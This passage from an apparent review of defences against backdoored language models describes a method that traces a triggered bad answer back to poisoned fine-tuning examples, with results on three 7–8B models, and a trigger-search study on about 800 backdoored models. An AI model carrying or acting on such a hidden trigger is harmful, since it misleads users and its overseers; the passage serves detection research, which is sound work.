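3. Join the two vectors into a signature, and compute the same signature for the bad answer and its prompt.
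4. Rank the training examples by how closely their signatures point in the same direction as that of the bad answer.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on data with a planted backdoor. For each model, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. None of the six competing methods got above 8%, and most were close to 5%, the rate a random ranking would give if 250 of 5,000 examples were poisoned.

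These results are much better than those of most screens in this section, but the task is easier because the defender already has a prompt that triggers the backdoor. The method can't be used until someone has seen the model misbehave, because it needs a bad answer to trace. The results do suggest that poisoned examples have similar signatures, so a defender could try clustering the signatures without first having a bad answer. Natural clusters would probably be a problem for that approach too.

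A defender can also search the trained model for the trigger and use it to produce a bad answer. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 800 backdoored models without access to the training data. When they tested about 24,000 candidate strings one at a time, they found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had included the real trigger among the candidates. None of their methods reliably found every backdoor.
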